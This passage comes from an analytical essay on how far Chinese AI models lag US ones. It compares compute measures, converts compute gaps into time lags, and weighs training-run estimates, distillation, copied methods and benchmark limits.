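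The network between the chips could also be an obstacle. A site that only serves users needs fast links inside each supernode and ordinary links between supernodes. If DeepSeek builds Ulanqab that way, it will use much less optical equipment, but would probably need months to add the missing links before it could pretrain on the whole site. If it builds the full network from the start, 160,000 Ascend 950DTs could do about six times Kimi K3's estimated pretraining in 90 days, based on Cunningham's figure of 27,000 chips for one such run.

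## How well each measure fits the models produced so far

If only compute mattered, all three measures would imply longer lags for Chinese models than analysts observed in 2026. But Chinese developers can also use new methods, copy published research and train on the answers of American models. Nobody knows how much these help, so it is hard to say which measure fits best.

### Converting a compute gap into time

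Suppose the compute behind the leading models grows by the same factor every year. A country that is behind then has as much compute as the leader had some time ago:

> lag in years = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Epoch AI puts the growth of frontier training runs at four to five times a year. At 4.5 times, the gaps in national totals and in largest sites come to:

> 7-fold gap: 1.95 ÷ 1.50 ≈ 1.3 years
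>
> 14-fold gap: 2.64 ÷ 1.50 ≈ 1.8 years

The growth rate is uncertain because public data on closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, is sparser after early 2025. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models gives no training compute estimates for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and labels those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. If growth had slowed to threefold a year, the two lags would be 1.8 and 2.4 years.

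The calculation also assumes that a developer whose compute is behind uses equally old methods, which is usually wrong. A Chinese developer with the compute the leader had 1.3 years ago can use methods published this year. Epoch AI's estimate of the longest worthwhile training run assumed that better methods triple what each operation achieves every year. If that is right and everyone learns of the methods immediately, the leader's effective compute grows 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold a year, so the same compute gap corresponds to less time.

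| Measure | Gap | Lag with equally old methods | Lag with the newest methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developer's fleet | 4 to 1 | 11 months | 6 months |
| National total, by user | 5 to 1 | 13 months | 7 months |
| National total, by location | 7 to 1 | 16 months | 9 months |
| Largest site | 14 to 1 | 21 months | 12 months |

Real developers are somewhere between the two columns, since they learn some methods late and others never.

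### Observed lags

The shortest recent estimate of the lag comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which covers models whose parameters anyone can download. It compares each one with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached that score in early September.

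The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the parameters on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Moonshot had launched the model by October 23, according to *Moonshot AI launches new flagship Kim K3.1 Pro model with 3T parameters* (Deutscher, 2026). Using that date instead of November 4 would reduce the lag to about 52 days.

Other estimates use different tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI summarizes its own cybersecurity result in *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

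| What is compared | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Open-weight models since January 2026, average | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Open-weight models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
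| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| All Chinese models since 2023, average | 7 months | Epoch AI |

Only the last row compares the two countries directly. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. China's lag on this index has ranged from 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI's data includes models up to December 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro led with 154.0 points and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, had 145.3. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 8.7-point gap equalled about seven and a half months of progress.

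The other rows compare open models with closed ones. Chinese developers make most of the best open models, but some keep their strongest models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max. The best Chinese model may therefore be closer to the frontier than the best open one.

The conversion from points to months can also change the estimated lag. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed by an average of 8 points since January 2026, which it equates to four months. At the frontier's trend of 14 points a year, 8 points would take seven months. Both figures could be right if the frontier has risen faster than that this year.

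An analyst can compare a trailing model with the frontier model just above it, compare it with the one just below, or fit smooth lines to both groups. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers smooth lines because the first method underestimates the lag and the second overestimates it. Raschka uses the first method, which tends to give short lags. A percentage gap is even harder to interpret. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026), but a few percent on a nearly solved benchmark can represent many months of progress.

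All these estimates leave out models that developers haven't released. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before the public did, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release was about four months, minus however long Moonshot had its own model before releasing it. Unreleased American models make the true lag longer than the public one, probably by more when developers hold back their strongest models for safety reasons or reserve them for selected customers.

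In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes as rivaling the best American models on key benchmarks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The two views don't directly conflict, since K3 could be close on general benchmarks and still be well behind in hacking.

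### What recent Chinese models took to train

Training-compute estimates offer a more direct test, because they show whether developers actually used clusters as large as those in the comparisons. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many chips K3 used, how much text it trained on or how many chip-hours it took, as Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* notes. But Cunningham's figures put its pretraining at about 2.4 times that of Meituan's LongCat 2.0, or roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, so this would imply:

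> 2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 38 trillion tokens

The estimate is believable because it is close to the 35 trillion tokens Meituan used. If the true number were between 20 and 60 trillion, K3's pretraining would have taken between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

Less information is available about Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Its predecessor GLM-5 uses 40 billion parameters per token and the earlier GLM-4.5 uses 32 billion, according to *GLM-5* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that training GLM-4.5 took 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which corresponds to about 23 trillion tokens. If GLM-5 trained on at least as much text, it needed at least 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations. GLM-5.3 probably needed at least as many if it is the same size.

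The table converts these figures and Epoch AI's estimates for other models into the number of H100e needed to finish each run in 90 days at 35% utilization and 16-bit precision.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | H100e for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 1,500 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,600 |
| GLM-5 | at least 5.5 × 10²⁴ | at least 2,000 |
| LongCat 2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3,700 |
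| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 5,600 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 8,900 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 25,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 190,000 |

None of the Chinese runs would have needed a site nearly as large as China's largest. VNET's campus in Inner Mongolia has about 14 times as many H100e as K3's run would have used. Z.ai reportedly has several clusters of more than 10,000 Chinese chips each. If those chips are Ascend 910Cs, each cluster has at least 7,600 H100e, more than three times as many as GLM-5 would have needed under the minimum estimate. Meituan's cluster was four or five times the size needed for a 90-day run, so LongCat could finish in about a month.

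Moonshot's own compute was probably a closer match for its K3 run. Wallstreetcn guesses that Moonshot had thousands of chips comparable to Nvidia's Hoppers but no large installation of newer systems like the GB200 NVL72. If the final run took a fifth of all the compute used on K3, the whole project would have used about 11,000 H100e for a year. On that estimate, Moonshot's own chip supply limited K3 much more than the size of China's largest site did.

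Where those chips were is disputed. *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5* (James, 2026) reports that Moonshot's disclosures suggest it used Nvidia chips designed for export to China and chips from another, unnamed supplier. Michael Kratsios of the White House alleged that it also used GB300s in Thailand. About 3,500 GB300s could in theory have done the pretraining in 90 days, and one foreign data center could easily hold that many. Rented chips could therefore have been enough to pretrain K3 even if they were a tiny part of China's total compute.

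American models' scores don't follow the size of the training run very closely either. Grok 4 took about as much compute as the original Colossus could provide in 90 days, so the largest cluster produced the largest known run. But GPT-5, released a month later, scored 2.6 points higher on Epoch AI's index with about an eighth of the compute. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as Grok 3 with roughly a ninetieth of the compute. That comparison makes DeepSeek look better than it should, because R1 was one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and that technique brought an unusually large improvement in efficiency.

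By these figures, the gap in training compute depends heavily on which models one compares. GPT-5 used about 4 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max, and Grok 4 used about 33 times as much. The first ratio is close to the gap between developers' fleets, and the second is more than twice the gap between the largest sites.

### Better methods and published research

Chinese developers could make up for some of their missing compute by finding better methods than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers this unlikely as a general explanation. A shortage of chips encourages risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has had several good ones. But American developers can test many more ideas, and some methods save more compute in larger runs. American developers also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with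 $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Kimi K3 is a reasonable counterexample. Wallstreetcn credits changes to the model's design and training system with a nearly 2.5-fold improvement in training efficiency. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) traces the model to months of work that Moonshot's chief executive described in March. A 2.5-fold gain that rivals lacked would equal about four months of growth at 13.5-fold a year. But Moonshot published a detailed technical report, so American developers can adopt whatever was new to them.

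Developers that trail the leader can also copy its methods. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months. But even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would use those months to improve further.

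This could produce a lag that depends little on compute. If a rival needs two months to work out a new method and three to train a model, it will be five months behind whether the leader has four or seven times its compute, provided it has enough chips for the run. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a similar cycle, in which the gap widens when a leading developer finds a new method and narrows as others copy it.

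Moonshot itself expects copying to become less effective. According to genaiassembling's summary in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company argues that open models have improved mainly through work after pretraining and have mostly stayed at around a trillion parameters. If this continues, Moonshot expects open models to become more alike while the strongest closed models pull further ahead. It made K3 much larger to avoid that. The argument supports the view that large pretraining runs matter, although K3 needed far fewer chips than China's largest sites have.

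### Distillation

The Next Web reported that on September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training on the answers of American models. The Trump administration had already issued threats in July amid accusations of intellectual property theft, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). In talks that month, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

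Distillation doesn't take much data. Epoch AI notes that researchers distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But the benefit varies greatly between skills. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 7 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 92.8% on a math test, compared with R1's 97.3%. On difficult science questions, it scored 49.1%, compared with R1's 71.5%.

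Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks, though probably not tenfold. A threefold saving would shrink a 14-fold gap to less than fivefold. With the newest methods, the lag predicted from the largest site would then fall from 12 months to 7, and the lag predicted from the national total by location would fall from 9 months to 4.

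*Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that distillation contributed little to K3, because a model this strong must owe most of its quality to Moonshot's own work on data, design and scale. That is plausible, since K3 ranked above all but two closed models on Artificial Analysis's index. But a high rank doesn't rule out a large benefit from distillation, because a developer can train a strong pretrained model on answers from an even stronger one. Moonshot still needs its own chips for reinforcement learning, because distillation can't replace that trial and error.

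The source of an improvement affects how long it will last. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish capabilities that China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States, including through smuggled chips and distillation. They ask what would happen to the gap if American developers slowed down. A developer that relies on distillation would have less to gain each month from an American model that had stopped improving, whereas one with enough compute could keep improving its models.

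### What benchmarks miss

Chinese models may look closer to the frontier than they are, because developers can tune models to well-known tests. Open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that some of this tuning happens with them. Epoch AI warns that distilled models are especially likely to do well on a few benchmarks and worse elsewhere, particularly at recalling facts. Larger pretraining runs improve factual knowledge, so a test that requires little of it could fail to measure some of the benefit of extra compute.

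Benchmarks also don't measure how many people can use a model. Soon after K3's launch, Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions because demand had strained its computing capacity, according to DIGITIMES. This is consistent with Heim's argument for national totals, that a country can produce a model near the frontier and still be unable to provide it widely. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. This revenue gap is at least as large as the gap in national compute, but the gap in use is probably smaller because Chinese prices are lower.

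How far Chinese models lag behind US ones is a poor test of total national compute as a measure. Heim expected Chinese models to catch up despite a large difference in total compute, so a three-month lag doesn't count against his argument. It counts more against the claim that a country's largest site determines how good its models can be.

### Observations that could separate the measures

The data so far cover two countries since 2023, and the United States has led on every measure throughout. They show that a compute gap doesn't convert directly into a lag, since a direct conversion would put China 11 to 21 months behind. They can't show which gap matters most, because a seven-month lag fits the national total by user if developers share methods immediately, and fits the largest site if distillation also cuts the compute needed threefold.

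Two comparisons between companies favor measuring the compute that a model's developers actually use. In mid-2026 SpaceX had the largest cluster, but Anthropic had about twice as much compute overall, and in December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's ranking. Amazon is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, yet its open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Amazon rents many of its chips to others, including Anthropic, and the companies also differ in talent and experience.

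The most useful evidence would be the operations, chips and duration of each final training run, published by developers in both countries. Analysts could then check how much of the largest sites those runs used and whether bigger runs produced better models after accounting for methods. Reports of how much training data came from other companies' models would help separate the effect of compute from that of distillation.

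Changes that affect only one measure would also help test the two. The November 2026 rule on remote access should reduce the compute available to Chinese companies but not the size of the largest site in China. If companies that rented heavily abroad fall further behind and other Chinese developers don't, that would support counting compute by who uses it. The test will be imperfect because American companies are making distillation harder at the same time.

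VNET's campus, China's largest site, could test whether the size of the largest cluster matters. It may triple to 388,000 H100e by September 2027. If ByteDance is the tenant and uses most of the campus for one run, it could train a model with about 40 times K3's estimated pretraining compute in 90 days. If that model showed a large improvement on private benchmarks, and Chinese developers with comparable fleets but smaller clusters did not improve similarly, that would be good evidence that the largest cluster matters. If ByteDance used the campus mainly to serve Doubao, the expansion would provide little evidence about training.
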